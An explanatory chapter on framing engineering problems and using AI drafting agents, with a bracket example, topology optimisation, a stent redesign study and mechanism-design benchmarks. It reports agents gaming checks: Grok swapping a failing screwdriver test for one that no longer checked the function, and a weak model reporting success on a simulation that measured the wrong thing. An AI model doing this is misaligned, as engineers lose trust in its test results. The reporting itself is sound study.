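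The stress is highest where the bar meets the machine. For a bar of thickness *t* it is 6*FL*/(*bt*²), so the thinnest bar that meets the limit has

*t* = √(6*FL*/(*b*σ)) = √(6 × 2,000 × 100/(30 × 138)) = 17.0 mm.

The AI returns this bar, and its arithmetic is correct. But the bracket supports one end of a roller that guides a conveyor belt, and the belt drifts sideways if that end drops by more than 0.2 mm. The drop is δ = 4*FL*³/(*Ebt*³), where *E* is the stiffness of aluminium, 69 gigapascals (69,000 MPa). For the 17.0 mm bar it comes to 0.79 mm, about four times too much. To stay within 0.2 mm, the bar needs

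*t* = ∛(4*FL*³/(*Eb*δ)) = ∛(4 × 2,000 × 100³/(69,000 × 30 × 0.2)) = 26.8 mm,

which a workshop would round up to 27. The thicker bar uses 58 percent more metal. Its highest stress is only about 56 MPa, so the one test in the original frame no longer has any influence on the design.

A more capable AI could have made the first part worse. Aluminium alloys differ a lot in strength but hardly at all in stiffness. If the AI had been free to pick an alloy twice as strong, it would have returned a 12.0 mm bar to save metal, and that bar drops 2.2 mm.

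The corrected frame may still be too narrow, because it fixes the length at 100 mm. When stiffness sets the thickness, the thickness is proportional to the length, so the amount of metal grows with the square of the length. A 60 mm bracket would need to be only 16.1 mm thick and use 36 percent as much metal as the 100 mm one. Whether 60 mm is possible depends on the reason for the 100 mm figure. A guard may block a shorter bracket, or somebody may have copied the figure from an old drawing.

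### Why requirements go missing

Herbert Simon, an American economist and one of the founders of AI research, explained how a competent designer can overlook something she knows. In *The Structure of Ill Structured Problems*, Simon (1973) listed the requirements for a well-structured problem, including a definite test for any proposed solution, a mechanical way to apply the test, and a defined space containing everything the solver might consider. Designing a house meets none of these requirements. The architect starts with little more than the family's size and a budget, which Simon expected him to multiply by 1.5 or 2 before accepting it. The materials he might consider include wood, field stone, camel hides and ice.

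In Simon's account, the architect works on one piece of the house at a time, and each piece reminds him of its own requirements. When he gets to the heating, he remembers that the house should stay at 70 degrees when it is −5 outside. The heating is then a fairly well-structured problem, although the house as a whole is not. But a later decision can break a requirement that an earlier one satisfied, and some requirements may stay "dormant" because nothing in the work calls them up. The engineer with the bracket, for example, knew about the belt, but nothing in the stress calculation reminded her of it.

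Simon concluded that real-world problems are ill structured and become well structured only when someone prepares them for a solver. The formula for a 17.0 mm bar looks like a complete problem because whoever prepared it left out the belt.

In the same year, Horst Rittel and Melvin Webber, who taught design and planning at Berkeley, described a harder kind of problem, which they called wicked. People with different interests disagree about what the problem is, each way of stating it already implies a solution, and the planner can't tell when she has finished. She can't experiment freely, because every real attempt has consequences she can't undo. The bracket is a tame problem, since a failed one wastes only some metal and an afternoon. Deciding whether the factory should have a conveyor at all is closer to wicked, because the conveyor would replace some of the people who carry boxes.

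Engineers can also treat a problem as tame and find out later that it wasn't. Fischer (2026), in *Hybrid Human-AI Socio-Technical Environments in the Digital Age*, gives the example of cockpit doors. After the hijackings of 11 September 2001, new rules required bulletproof doors that stayed locked during flight, with locks that only the people inside could control. On 24 March 2015, a Germanwings co-pilot used such a door to lock out his captain and flew the aircraft into a mountain, killing all 150 people on board. Fischer argues that the designers framed the problem as keeping intruders out, when they should have asked how to keep the cockpit under safe control whoever was in it.

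Fischer himself asks whether such stories rely on hindsight, and this one may. Even the wider frame would not have settled the design, because if the captain can always open the door from outside, a hijacker can force him to open it.

Donald Schön, an American philosopher who studied how professionals work, called this part of the job problem setting. The practitioner chooses which features of a confusing situation to attend to and what kind of problem to treat them as. He thought the practitioner couldn't finish this before starting on the solution. He told Bennett in *Reflective Conversation with Materials* that no direct path leads from a designer's intention to the outcome, and that the designer understands the problem in new ways as she makes new moves.

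### A procedure for writing a frame

An engineer can still find many of the missing requirements before she asks for a draft. The steps below are common sense drawn from these accounts and the bracket, and they have not been tested as a method.

1. Describe the trouble before naming a part. "The belt drifts off the roller" is a problem, while "we need a stronger bracket" is already a solution.
2. Write at least one rival description. The Dutch design researcher Kees Dorst uses a template for this: if the problem of X is approached as if it were Y, then the solution could be Z. If the drifting belt is approached as a problem of adjustment, the solution could be a roller mount that a fitter can realign, and the bracket may sag as much as it likes.
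3. List the people who will make, fit, use, clean, repair and pay for the thing, and ask each of them what would make them reject it. Simon quotes an account of how the British Admiralty designed battleships, in which some fourteen departments had a say in the final details.
4. State the goal as something to increase or reduce, such as weight, and treat the other requirements as limits.
5. Give a reason for every constraint. If nobody can supply one, try removing it.
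6. Write down the assumptions, including the obvious ones. The bracket formulas assume a steady load and a machine frame that doesn't give way.
7. Turn each need into a test with a number and a method of measurement.
8. Imagine the finished thing in use, and look for ways in which it could pass every test and still fail.

For the bracket, the result might look like this.

| Part of the frame | First version | Revised version |
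|---|---|---|
| Problem | The machine needs a bracket | The belt drifts when the roller tilts |
| Whose needs | The designer's | Also the machine operator's and the fitter's |
| Goal | Least weight | Least weight |
| Constraints | Aluminium, 100 mm long, 30 mm wide | Aluminium, 30 mm wide, as short as the guard allows |
| Assumptions | None written down | Steady load of 2 kN, rigid machine frame |
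| Tests | Stress of at most 138 MPa | The same, and a drop of at most 0.2 mm under full load |

Some bad frames are easy to spot. A word like "robust" without a number leaves the AI to choose the test. If all the requirements come from one person, the frame probably omits somebody else's. If every draft passes first time, the tests may be too weak, and if none passes, two of the constraints may conflict. The most useful sign is that the engineer rejects a draft for a reason that is not in the frame. She should add the reason to the frame before she asks for another draft, or the AI may make the same mistake again.

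Engineers don't have to frame every problem from scratch. Simon and his colleague Allen Newell pointed out that if structuring were the only real work in problem solving, only the first of a series of similar tasks would be a problem. They were arguing against exaggerating the importance of structure, but their point is also a reason to keep old frames. Once somebody has added a limit on sagging to the firm's standard frame for brackets, the next 200 engineers don't have to remember it, though they still have to notice when a new bracket isn't like the old ones.

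### Designers who change the brief

The procedure assumes that an engineer can work out what the problem is before she sees any solutions. The main objection is that designers discover the problem by trying to solve it.

In *Creativity in the design process*, Dorst and Cross (2001) studied nine industrial designers with 5 to 20 years of experience. Each had two and a half hours to produce a concept for a litter disposal system in a new Dutch train, while thinking aloud in front of two cameras. The researchers had prepared sheets of information on separate topics, such as production techniques and a survey of passengers, and handed one over whenever a designer asked about its topic. Five design teachers later scored the concepts.

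None of the designers treated the brief as fixed. In the 26th minute, one of them thought of replacing the bins with a hole in the floor of the train, and asked whether that would be outside the assignment. He was shocked to learn that the toilets already emptied onto the rails this way, and made it his goal to change that too. His concept got the highest score for creativity. Another designer, whose concept scored highest overall, expanded the task from a bin to a whole system for getting litter off the train, then cut it back as time ran short.

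In the clearest example, all nine designers combined facts from different parts of the sheets. Newspapers made up 40 percent of the contents of the bins, passengers left them on the luggage racks, and the cleaners complained about collecting them. The designers decided to keep newspapers out of the bins. This idea led them to redefine the problem, compare the new version with their earlier ideas and alter the design to match. Dorst and Cross call this co-evolution, in which the problem and the solution develop together until they fit.

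All nine designers presented the idea as original, although all 21 students who did the same task in an earlier study had also thought of it. The researchers had supplied the clues, so the experiment can't show how often such discoveries happen in real projects. Nine people doing one laboratory task are also a small basis for a general theory. But *Collaborative Problem-solution Co-evolution in Creative Design*, a later study of design teams in practice, found that such episodes occurred regularly, that the team leader often started them, and that they tended to occur alongside expressions of uncertainty.

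However, designers shouldn't necessarily rush into solutions. Kruger and Cross (2006) re-analysed the same nine designers' sessions in *Solution driven versus problem driven design*. They classed three designers as solution-driven because they skimmed the brief, generated ideas and adjusted the problem to fit those ideas, and three as problem-driven because they concentrated on defining the task. The solution-driven designers averaged higher for creativity (5.9 out of 10, against 5.1) but lower for overall quality (4.6, against 5.2). With three people in each group, one unusual designer can change an average considerably. The problem-driven group included both the best overall score, 7.0, and one of the worst, 3.8.

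Kruger and Cross also found that, on average, 41 percent of the designers' statements were about gathering information, identifying requirements or defining the problem, and 27 percent were about generating partial solutions. If talk is a rough guide to effort, an AI that generated all the partial solutions would take over only about a quarter of the work. The last step of the procedure recommends picturing the product in use. Two of the designers made 15 and 17 percent of their statements while doing this, and the other seven made at most 3 percent. The two got middling overall scores of 4.6 and 5.6, so the study gives that step no particular support.

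A team that accepts the objection can still use the procedure, but it should treat the frame as a draft too. It can send the AI an early frame and leave time to rewrite it after seeing the AI's draft solutions.

### Whether cheap drafts speed up reframing

If designers learn what the problem is by trying solutions, then an AI that drafts solutions quickly should help them learn it sooner. In the illustrative team, a task takes eight hours by hand and an AI draft takes 0.2 hours. If the engineer spends half an hour looking at each draft, she can get through 11 in the time it would take her to make one by hand. One of them might remind her of the belt before anyone has cut metal.

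A team that discovers a flawed assumption while testing a rover has much more work to redo than a designer who discovers one in a sketch. *Toward AI-Augmented Cooperative Engineering Workflows* (Sadik, Joublin and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of student teams that build rovers for a European competition, with 104 responses from 14 teams. Many teams estimated that they spent 20 to 40 percent of their time in design, development, integration and testing on revisiting earlier work. Of the respondents, 48 percent named the return from testing to design as a frequent cycle of rework. Unclear task definitions and requirements were the most common problem in assigning work, at 23 percent. These are students' own estimates, and some of the rework may have been worthwhile co-evolution of problem and solution.

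Easily produced drafts help only if someone notices what is wrong with them. A drawing of a 17.0 mm bar doesn't show that the bar will sag. The Procter & Gamble workshop showed that a team also can't count on people to choose well among many ideas. An engineer who skims 11 drafts and takes the neatest may learn less about the problem than one who struggles with a single design.

Shin and colleagues ran a more direct test of whether AI improves people's frames. They asked 280 people with design experience to reframe one of three everyday problems. In one, a growing office can no longer agree on where to have lunch together, and the tradition is falling apart. The researchers randomly assigned participants to work alone or with OpenAI's GPT-4o. Some of those with AI got complete frames at the press of a button, some followed Dorst's nine-step method with AI suggestions, and some chatted with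 the AI however they liked. Fifteen participants who had done well in a quiz on reframing then rated the results without knowing which method had produced them.

The frames made with AI were not significantly more novel or useful than the others. The AI also did not clearly save time. People working alone took 23 minutes on average, and the three AI groups took between 21 and 28. Yet the AI groups rated its helpfulness at 61 to 65 on an index whose creators treat scores from 50 to 90 as good support. The developers in METR's study had similarly misjudged whether AI made them faster.

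Of the 218 people who used AI, 93 reported difficulty building on its ideas, most often because the ideas weren't novel. One complained that the AI suggested practical outcomes but missed the "why" of the shared lunch, including people's wish to keep it casual.

Shin and colleagues conclude that AI has no benefit in reframing, but their data can't establish that. They designed the experiment to detect medium-sized effects, so it could have missed a small benefit. They also removed many of the original 456 participants afterwards, including those who were given AI but didn't use it, so the remaining groups may have differed in more than their tools. The model they tested in August 2024, GPT-4o, is several generations old. Most importantly for the argument about easily produced drafts, participants only wrote down a direction for a solution. None of them saw a draft fail and changed the frame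 as a result, so that argument remains largely untested.

The experiment also suggested that AI widens the gap between strong and weak designers. Among people who used AI, those who knew more about reframing wrote frames that were 12.5 percent more novel than the others' (*p* = 0.01). The difference was not significant among people who worked alone, but there were only 62 of them, 18 in the more knowledgeable group, so a gap of the same size could easily have gone undetected. The result is therefore weak evidence for having experienced engineers frame problems with AI, though a firm might still prefer to do so.

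### What people still supply

Licklider hoped that computers would help formulate problems as well as solve them. Simon gave a reason to think they could when he argued in a 1973 paper that AI needed no new kind of technique to handle ill-structured problems. He sketched a system in which one part solves a small, well-structured problem while another detects familiar features and retrieves further requirements from a large memory. A language model trained on thousands of engineering texts can do something similar. If an engineer asked it what requirements a roller bracket has to satisfy, its answer would probably include sagging.

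The AI can account for this belt starting to drift at 0.2 mm only if somebody has measured it and put the figure where the AI can find it. Even with a longer list of requirements, the engineer would still have to decide which to sacrifice. If the stiff bracket is too heavy for one fitter to lift, someone has to decide whether the fitter's back or the operator's belt comes first, and the answer depends on whose needs the firm thinks matter.

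In the experiments so far, people did much of the framing before the AI received anything. Shin and colleagues wrote the three problems, standard prompts and answer template, and chose novelty and usefulness as the criteria. The designers picked which frames to submit, and other designers judged them. At Procter & Gamble, the problems came from the participants' own business units. Neither experiment can show how well an AI alone would find a problem worth solving.

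Fischer thinks an AI might have improved the framing of the cockpit door problem. The committees of the time had plenty of security specialists and aeronautical engineers but, he argues, too few people who knew about pilots' mental health. A language model that combined accident reports with psychiatric research could have raised the possibility of a threat from inside the cockpit. He admits that the evidence from Shin and colleagues suggests otherwise. Asking a current model can't settle the matter, because its training data almost certainly includes accounts of the Germanwings crash.

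Sadik and colleagues propose an AI assistant that would point out unclear acceptance criteria and clarify requirements, but so far they have published only an outline of it. In *A Beautiful Mind*, Koon (2025) recommends more generally, also without data, that tools help people explore a problem before offering any conclusion. An engineer could do this by framing the problem herself and then asking the AI to look for flaws in her framing. She might ask for ten ways in which a part could pass all her tests and still fail, or for the constraint whose removal would save the most metal. She would then have to sort through irrelevant warnings, such as those about sea air and earthquakes, to find the useful one about the belt.

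## Getting draft solutions from the AI

Once the frame is written, the engineer can get drafts from two kinds of software. An optimiser turns the frame into an equation and searches for the shape that gives the best value. An agent built on a language model proposes a design, runs a simulation or test, reads the result and tries again. The optimiser improves only the quantity in its equation, while the agent can also use what its model learned in training about similar parts.

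### Topology optimisation

Topology optimisation works out where a part needs material. The engineer specifies the space the part may fill, the points that hold it, the loads, the material and the amount of it the part may use. The software divides the space into small elements and gives each element *e* a density *x*ₑ between 0 (empty) and 1 (solid). It then looks for the densities that

minimise *c*(*x*) = *U*ᵀ*KU*, subject to *KU* = *F* and Σ*v*ₑ*x*ₑ ≤ *V*.

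*F* lists the forces on the corners of the elements, and *U* lists how far each corner moves. *K* is the stiffness matrix, which depends on the densities and links the movements to the forces. *KU* = *F* means that the part is in balance under its loads. In the volume limit, *v*ₑ is the volume of an element and *V* is the total volume the engineer allows. The result *c* is called compliance. Since *KU* = *F*, it equals *U*ᵀ*F*, the sum of each force multiplied by the distance its point moves, and it is low when the part deforms very little under its loads.

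A workshop can't make half-dense aluminium, so the software has to discourage densities between 0 and 1. It usually does this by multiplying each element's stiffness by the cube of its density, *x*ₑ³. An element at half density then uses half the metal of a solid one but provides only an eighth of the stiffness, which is an inefficient use of metal.

1. Spread the permitted metal evenly over the space.
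2. Solve *KU* = *F* to find the movements.
3. For each element, calculate how much *c* would fall if the element had slightly more metal.
4. Average these values over neighbouring elements, which prevents checkerboard patterns and hair-thin struts.
5. Move metal from the elements where it helps least to those where it helps most, keeping the total within *V*.
6. Repeat from step 2 until the densities hardly change.

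Someone then has to turn the result into smooth geometry and check it again, because the smoothing changes the part.

This illustrative example can be worked out by hand. Two straps of equal size hold up a rigid bar that can move only straight down under a load *F*. When solid, the left strap has a stiffness of 2*k* and the right strap has a stiffness of *k*. The engineer allows enough metal for one solid strap, so the straps' densities add up to 1.

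| Density of left strap | Density of right strap | Combined stiffness | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.375*k* | 2.67*F*²/*k* |
| 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.713*k* | 1.40*F*²/*k* |
| 1 | 0 | 2*k* | 0.50*F*²/*k* |

The software removes the right strap, which is correct for the problem as stated. But if that strap was a backup in case the left one broke, the engineer has to add a second load case, with the left strap missing, to keep it. Similarly, minimising compliance would have fixed the sagging conveyor bracket, but it doesn't limit stress unless she adds that constraint.

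With the same inputs and settings, the software normally returns the same shape. To get a different draft, the engineer has to change how she frames the problem, for example by allowing less metal or moving a support.

### Agents that simulate and revise

A drafting agent goes through a similar cycle, but it uses a language model instead of a formula to produce each change. The model reads the frame and writes a design as code or as a list of dimensions. An ordinary program builds the geometry and rejects anything impossible, and a simulator calculates stresses or movements. The model then uses these results to revise the design.

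It makes sense to leave the physics to a simulator because a language model can produce a convincing part without being able to predict whether it will hold. In *Physics-in-the-Loop*, Berger, Usama and colleagues (2026) argue that language models lack the physical understanding needed for reliable design, so they put established engineering tools inside the agent's cycle. *Self-Improving CAD Generation Agents with Finite Element Analysis as Feedback* (2026) takes a similar approach and adds 50 test briefs from sources such as patents and engineering standards. CAD stands for computer-aided design, and finite element analysis, as in step 2 above, divides a part into small elements and solves for its behaviour.

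*Engineering.ai* (Xu, Qi and colleagues, 2025) describes a set of agents organised like an engineering office. A "chief engineer" agent breaks a request into tasks for agents that handle aerodynamics, noise, structures and optimisation, all running on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each agent uses standard engineering software and saves its results in files for the others.

The developers asked for a light, quiet wing for a small drone, 200 mm long and 100 mm from front to back. The agents ran 12 airflow simulations on four standard wing profiles and picked one. They then simulated 432 internal structures for it, fitted a statistical model to the results, and used the model to find a design between those simulated. Xu and colleagues report that this design had 18.1 percent lower stress than the best of the 432, at almost the same weight. They also report that the whole process took two to three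 hours without anyone stepping in.

These claims are weaker than they sound. The lower stress is a prediction of 224 ± 51 MPa, against 274 MPa in the best simulated design, so the uncertainty is as large as the improvement. The reported 100 percent success rate means that all 432 simulations ran to the end, which is little evidence that the wings were good. The 12 airflow simulations never tested two profiles at the same speed and angle, so the agents couldn't separate the effect of the profile from the effect of the flying conditions.

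The request also emphasised low noise, but the agents calculated exactly the same noise for all four profiles at each speed, so noise did not affect the choice. Xu and colleagues treat this as a finding about wings, but it may instead mean that their calculation was insensitive to shape. At the lowest speed, it gave 135.8 decibels for a wing shorter than a forearm, roughly the noise of a jet taking off nearby. An engineer who saw that figure would probably have stopped the run.

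### A stent redesigned in 15 simulations

*AI agents can redesign engineering parts* (Starostina, Hermann and colleagues, 2026) provides much better evidence. It describes a system that used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to redesign a magnesium stent, a small metal scaffold that holds a narrowed blood vessel open. A doctor inserts the stent on a balloon, then inflates the balloon to expand the stent. Most of the bending happens at the crowns, the U-shaped turns in the stent's zigzag struts. Magnesium alloys stretch less before breaking than the alloys in permanent stents, so too much strain at the crowns can damage the stent.

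People did a lot of work before the run but did not intervene once it began. They built the simulation and wrote a description of the stent with about 1,650 adjustable values, from the width of the struts to small bumps on the edge of each crown. They set the goal of lowering the 90th percentile of the strains in the 60 crowns. They also required the new stent to open as wide as the old one, shorten no more as it expanded and use no more metal.

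The agent had 15 simulations, including one of the original design, and each took about two hours. It submitted up to three designs at a time, with predictions of how they would perform. It then received the strain in every crown and could analyse the full results with its own code.

The agent's first three designs used different ideas. Much longer legs between the crowns cut the strain measure by 15 percent but left the stent too narrow inside. Wider crown tips with shorter legs made the strain measure worse. Reshaping the edges of every crown, along with the links between the rings, cut it by 24 percent. The agent continued with the third idea, gradually lengthened the legs as well, and ended with a strain measure 32 percent below the original. The run took 35 hours and cost US$19 in language model fees.

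The researchers also tested whether the agent was using the simulation results or recalling facts about stents. They replayed part of the run with the results shuffled between crowns. The agent made 18 predictions of which crowns would be most strained in its next designs. In 14 of them it named crowns that were among the five most strained in the shuffled data, and in only one it named a crown that was among the five most strained in the real data. The agent had clearly read the numbers it was given, although this part of the test consisted of only two replays.

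For comparison, Starostina and colleagues gave the same number of simulations to Tosca, an industrial program that improves a part by moving points on its surface. Tosca cut the strain measure by 10 percent and then stopped improving. When it started from an early redesign by the agent, the combined reduction was 20 percent. The researchers used Tosca's standard settings and acknowledge that an expert might have done better.

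A specialist at the Helmholtz-Zentrum Hereon, one of the researchers' own institutes, checked one design in a more detailed simulation that the agent had never used. Strain was 14 percent lower than in the original, and damage at the most damaged spot was 63 percent lower. This is stronger evidence than the developers' own score, but the check wasn't fully independent and covered an earlier design instead of the best one. The researchers report no physical test of either design. They also ran the agent on the stent only twice, starting from an openly published research design, so it might improve a good commercial stent much less.

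### Passing the tests and missing the purpose

A stent gets shorter as it expands, which doctors don't want. In early trials, GPT-6 Astra made three proposals with the part identified as a stent, and two of them made the stent longer. A longer stent loses a smaller percentage of its length even if it shortens by just as many millimetres, so the researchers set the limit on shortening in millimetres.

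They also gave the model the same numbers without saying what the part was. The model moved a link away from a crown where the simulation's artificial supports had raised the strain. This did not improve the strain measure and made the stent shorten 66 percent more. An engineer should therefore tell the AI what the part is for, even when the numbers seem to define the problem completely.

Tosca's design failed in a different way. The stress it was set to reduce fell by 39 percent, but strain built up in small areas beside the links and supports that it wasn't allowed to reshape. The agent's design also had problems, which the agent couldn't detect because its own simulation left out the step of squeezing the stent onto its balloon. In the detailed simulation, that step took about 16 percent more force than before, and some crown tips touched.

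Mechanisms have more ways to fail like this because their parts have to work together. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Can It Actually Work?*, asked agents to design 46 kinds of mechanism, from scissors to alarm clocks, and tested the designs in simulation. They varied how much help the agents got with testing. The table shows how many of the 46 worked completely when the agent used GPT-6 Astra or xAI's Grok 4.6.

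| Help with testing | Astra | Grok |
|---|---|---|
| Written requirements only | 1 | 3 |
| A simulator, with the agent choosing the tests | 8 | 10 |
| Tests of every required function, reporting only pass or fail | 0 | 8 |
| The same tests, with details of each failure | 22 | 19 |

In the second arrangement, Astra ran its alarm clock for ten simulated minutes and tested the striker separately. It never tested setting the alarm, letting it ring and stopping it while the clock kept time. The hour wheel also collided with the alarm lever. When a demanding test of a ratchet screwdriver broke down numerically, Grok replaced it with a shorter one that no longer checked whether the screwdriver drove a screw. Grok didn't claim that the tool worked, but an engineer who saw only that the new test had run could easily have thought it did.

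Complete tests catch some of these failures. Anthropic's Fable 5.1 designed a gripper that passed a short trial. The full tests made it grip twice, and the object tipped over after the first release, so the second grip missed it. The new version passed after the agent widened the pads and the support and lowered the limit on the force driving the gripper.

These results come from the people who built the testing system, and GPT-6 Astra set up the final tests for every design, including its own. A low score in the table doesn't always mean the mechanism was broken. Some designs counted as failures because the evaluation was never completed, and Astra stopped early in 43 of the 46 runs where it was told only pass or fail. Even so, detailed tests of every function probably matter a great deal, since both models did much better with them than with a simulator alone.

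### How many drafts to ask for

If each draft succeeds with probability 0.3, independently of the others, the chance that all five drafts in a set will fail is 0.7⁵, or 17 percent, so the chance that at least one will succeed is 83 percent. The first draft contributes 30 percentage points of this and the fifth only 7.

In practice, drafts from the same model and problem statement tend to fail together, because a misunderstanding or a missing requirement affects all of them. Suppose the AI succeeds 60 percent of the time on half of an engineer's tasks and never on the other half. The average is still 30 percent, but five drafts per task now produce at least one success on only 0.5 × (1 − 0.4⁵), or 49 percent, of the tasks. A hundred drafts would raise that only to 50 percent.

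Data from Zhang and colleagues show how large this effect can be. They had Grok attempt each of the 46 mechanism tasks eight times, with no access to its other attempts, and 35 percent of the attempts succeeded. If every attempt at every task had been independent and equally likely to succeed, eight attempts would have solved about 45 of the 46 tasks. Grok solved 24. It solved seven tasks every time and never solved 22. The published counts for each task imply that one attempt solves 16 tasks on average, two solve 19, five solve between 22 and 23, and eight solve 24.

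Grok did much better when each new attempt could use the designs, tests and feedback from earlier ones, solving 36 tasks with up to eight attempts at each. This supports adding the reason for a failure to the frame before asking for another draft, and suggests giving the AI the failed draft as well.

Each extra draft also takes time to review. In the illustrative team, a draft and its review take 2.2 hours. If drafts are independent and succeed 30 percent of the time, each one saves an expected 0.3 × 8 = 2.4 hours of work by hand. The net gain of 0.2 hours per draft never makes up for the hour of framing. An engineer who continued until a draft succeeded would spend 1 + 2.2/0.3, or 8.3, hours on average, compared with 8 hours by hand.

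If one draft's failure makes the next more likely to fail, she should stop sooner. In the example with two kinds of task, one failure raises the chance that the AI can't do this task from 50 to 71 percent. The next draft then has only a 17 percent chance of success and saves an expected 1.4 hours, which is less than the time she would spend on it. So after a single failure, she should change the frame or do the task herself.

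More drafts also give her more chances to accept a bad one. Suppose 70 percent of drafts are flawed, she catches 92 percent of the flawed ones, and she takes the first draft she thinks is good. Her chance of accepting a flawed draft is 5.6 percent with one draft and 14 percent with up to five independent drafts. Automatic tests can reduce both problems by rejecting bad drafts before she sees them, but only for flaws that the tests cover.

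### Getting drafts that differ

Five drafts are of little use if they all contain the same idea. Starostina and colleagues repeated their first request to GPT-6 Astra and got the same main change, with uniform struts and no narrowing at the crowns. When they left the strain in each crown out of the request, it proposed the same kind of change, about half as large. The model was repeating its existing assumptions about stents, but an engineer who saw all three answers might think they confirmed the idea.

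Using several models may help more than asking one model repeatedly. Zhang and colleagues gave four models one attempt each at the 46 mechanism tasks, and the models together solved 34. Grok solved 24 when given eight independent attempts at each task. Some of this difference comes from ability, since Fable solved more tasks on its own than any other model did. But the models also succeeded at different tasks, so an engineer with access to more than one can benefit from trying several.

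The engineer's own ideas may also become less varied. Design fixation is the tendency to stay too close to an example one has seen. In a 1991 study, David Jansson and Steven Smith gave some designers an example along with the problem, and those designers tended to copy its features, even ones the instructions ruled out. An AI draft is also an example, and it usually looks more finished than a sketch. Designs could become more alike across a whole profession too. In a 2024 study of short stories, Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser found that ideas from AI improved individual stories but made them more alike. The effect on engineering could be smaller, because physical limits already make many parts, such as brackets, look alike.

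As a precaution, the engineer can sketch an idea of her own before she looks at any drafts. She can then ask for drafts that work in different ways, such as a welded bracket, a bent sheet and a mount that needs no bracket. Variety is probably most useful at the start. In the stent run, three quarters of the improvement came from the first three designs. Even the idea of longer legs, which had failed by itself, contributed to the final version.

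### Experiments with design teams

Before language models became common, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and their colleagues ran several experiments on AI in engineering teams. McComb, Boatwright and Cagan (2023) summarise them in *Focus and Modality*. In the best known, reported in *A cautionary tale about the impact of AI on human design teams* by Zhang, Raina, Cagan and McComb, some designers worked on bridges with an AI that was better at the task than people were. They did worse than the designers who worked without it. McComb and colleagues say that the better designers became lethargic and relied too much on the AI instead of their own insights.

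This is worse than a lack of synergy, because people performed less well with the AI than without it. The explanation sounds plausible, but it comes from two of the people who ran the study. The study also used a specialised AI from before 2021, so it is better evidence of how people can react to AI than of how much current tools help.

Later experiments by the group were more encouraging. In one from 2022, teams with AI assistance coordinated, performed and coped with disruptions better than teams without it. They also explored a wider range of designs, so AI doesn't always narrow the search. The researchers thought the AI had freed people to "think more and act less".

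In another, they replaced two of the five members of some teams with AI agents. Halfway through, the market changed and the teams had to solve a version of the problem that the agents hadn't trained on. The mixed teams still made about as much profit as the all-human ones, although the people had to communicate more with the agents after the change. This suggests that AI agents can replace some of a team's designers without making its performance better or worse.

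The group also tried an AI as a process manager for teams designing fleets of delivery drones. It monitored their messages and design changes and suggested adjustments to how they worked together. It did as well as human managers who had the same information and list of possible suggestions. An AI in this role drafts no designs, so there is no danger of designers relying on them.

### Delegating or steering

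An engineer can delegate a draft to the AI, checking the problem frame before it starts and the result after it finishes. Or she can steer, following the work and correcting it along the way. Unger and Narayanan, an economist and a computer scientist, think AI developers have concentrated too much on delegation. They write that in many systems with a human in the loop, the person is involved only at the start and the end.

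To steer the AI, the engineer needs it to work quickly enough for a conversation. Unger and Narayanan compare today's agents to a colleague who leaves the room for 20 minutes after every question. They hypothesize that faster agents could restore the absorbed concentration that many programmers say they lost when they began supervising agents. The AI also needs to show its sources, assumptions and intermediate steps so that the engineer can correct them.

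Some kinds of engineering will remain too slow to steer continuously, even with faster models. Each stent simulation took two hours, so an engineer who watched the whole run would have spent most of it waiting. For such work, it is better to delegate each round and check the results before starting the next.

While developing their system, the stent researchers also revised the problem after seeing attempts to solve it, like the designers who changed their brief for the train. At the end of a session, the agent listed changes it would have made but couldn't express, such as smooth local reinforcement at the shoulders of the crowns. The researchers added these options before the next session. Once the system was finished, they ran it without intervening.

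The best time for an engineer to step in is probably after the first round, when the drafts still contain different ideas. In the 35-hour stent run, that point came after about six hours. Someone who knew how hospitals prepare stents could have asked then about the force needed to squeeze each design onto its balloon. The last two rounds needed no supervision, because the agent moved no crown edge by more than 0.04 mm and the changes didn't improve the score by more than its random variation.

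She should also step in whenever the AI wants to change a test, an assumption or the simulation itself. Starostina and colleagues asked six language models to set up a simulation of a simple bar whose best design the researchers already knew. Five produced a working study in most of their sessions, but the weakest model accepted simulations that measured the wrong thing and reported success. If the AI can change both the design and the test, as Grok did with the screwdriver, the design may pass only because the AI made the test easier.

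Delegation works best when the tests cover nearly everything that matters and a bad draft can be discarded with little loss. Steering is more useful when the engineer will recognise a good design but can't fully describe it in advance. However, steering takes more of her time, and she may lose the variety she wanted from the AI by correcting it towards the solution she already had in mind. None of these experiments compared steering with delegation on the same task, so a firm that wants to know which suits its work will have to try both.

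## Reviewing the drafts

A reviewer has to check whether the draft meets the requirements in the frame and whether the frame itself is right. If a bracket bends further than the frame allows, anyone with the right formula can find the error. The 17.0 mm bar that let the conveyor belt drift met every written requirement. The error was in the frame, so only a reviewer who knew about the belt could have caught it.

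*The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) reports small experiments in which AI models reviewed Python functions, each with one planted bug. Anthropic's Claude found all five textbook bugs in every run, including a leap-year calculation that mishandled centuries. Other functions broke a professional convention that the code didn't mention. One scheduled aircraft maintenance only when flying hours and flight cycles had both reached their limits, although either should have been enough. Depending on the model and the convention, AI reviewers caught such bugs every time, some of the time or never, though five functions per experiment are too few to give a reliable rate. An engineer who has never worked in aviation would probably miss the maintenance bug too.

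Most of the evidence on review comes from software, where firms keep a record of every change. An engineer usually submits an AI's draft as a pull request, a proposed change to a shared body of code. A colleague reviews the request before anyone merges it. The engineer who submits it counts as its author, even if the AI wrote every line.

### A company that doubled its output

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company asked its engineers to use AI to double their output within a year, measured in merged pull requests per engineer per month. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines the company's records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The paper treats these results as an upper bound for the industry because the company put no limit on spending for AI tools and had many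 new projects.

The average active developer submitted 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. Some of that increase might have happened without AI. He et al. estimated AI's part using a staggered difference-in-differences design, which relies on developers starting to use AI in different months. It compares each developer's output before and after starting, then removes the change over the same months among colleagues whose use of AI didn't change. For example, if a developer went from 20 pull requests a month to 26 while those colleagues went from 20 to 22, the estimate would be that AI multiplied the developer's output by 1.3/1.1, or about 1.18.

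By the main estimate, AI raised a developer's output to 1.46 times its earlier level at the April 2026 rate of use. Output rose about 12 percent when developers started using AI, and the rest of the gain grew with accumulated use. This second part is less certain because developers who produce more code also accumulate more AI-written lines, so high output may partly cause high use.

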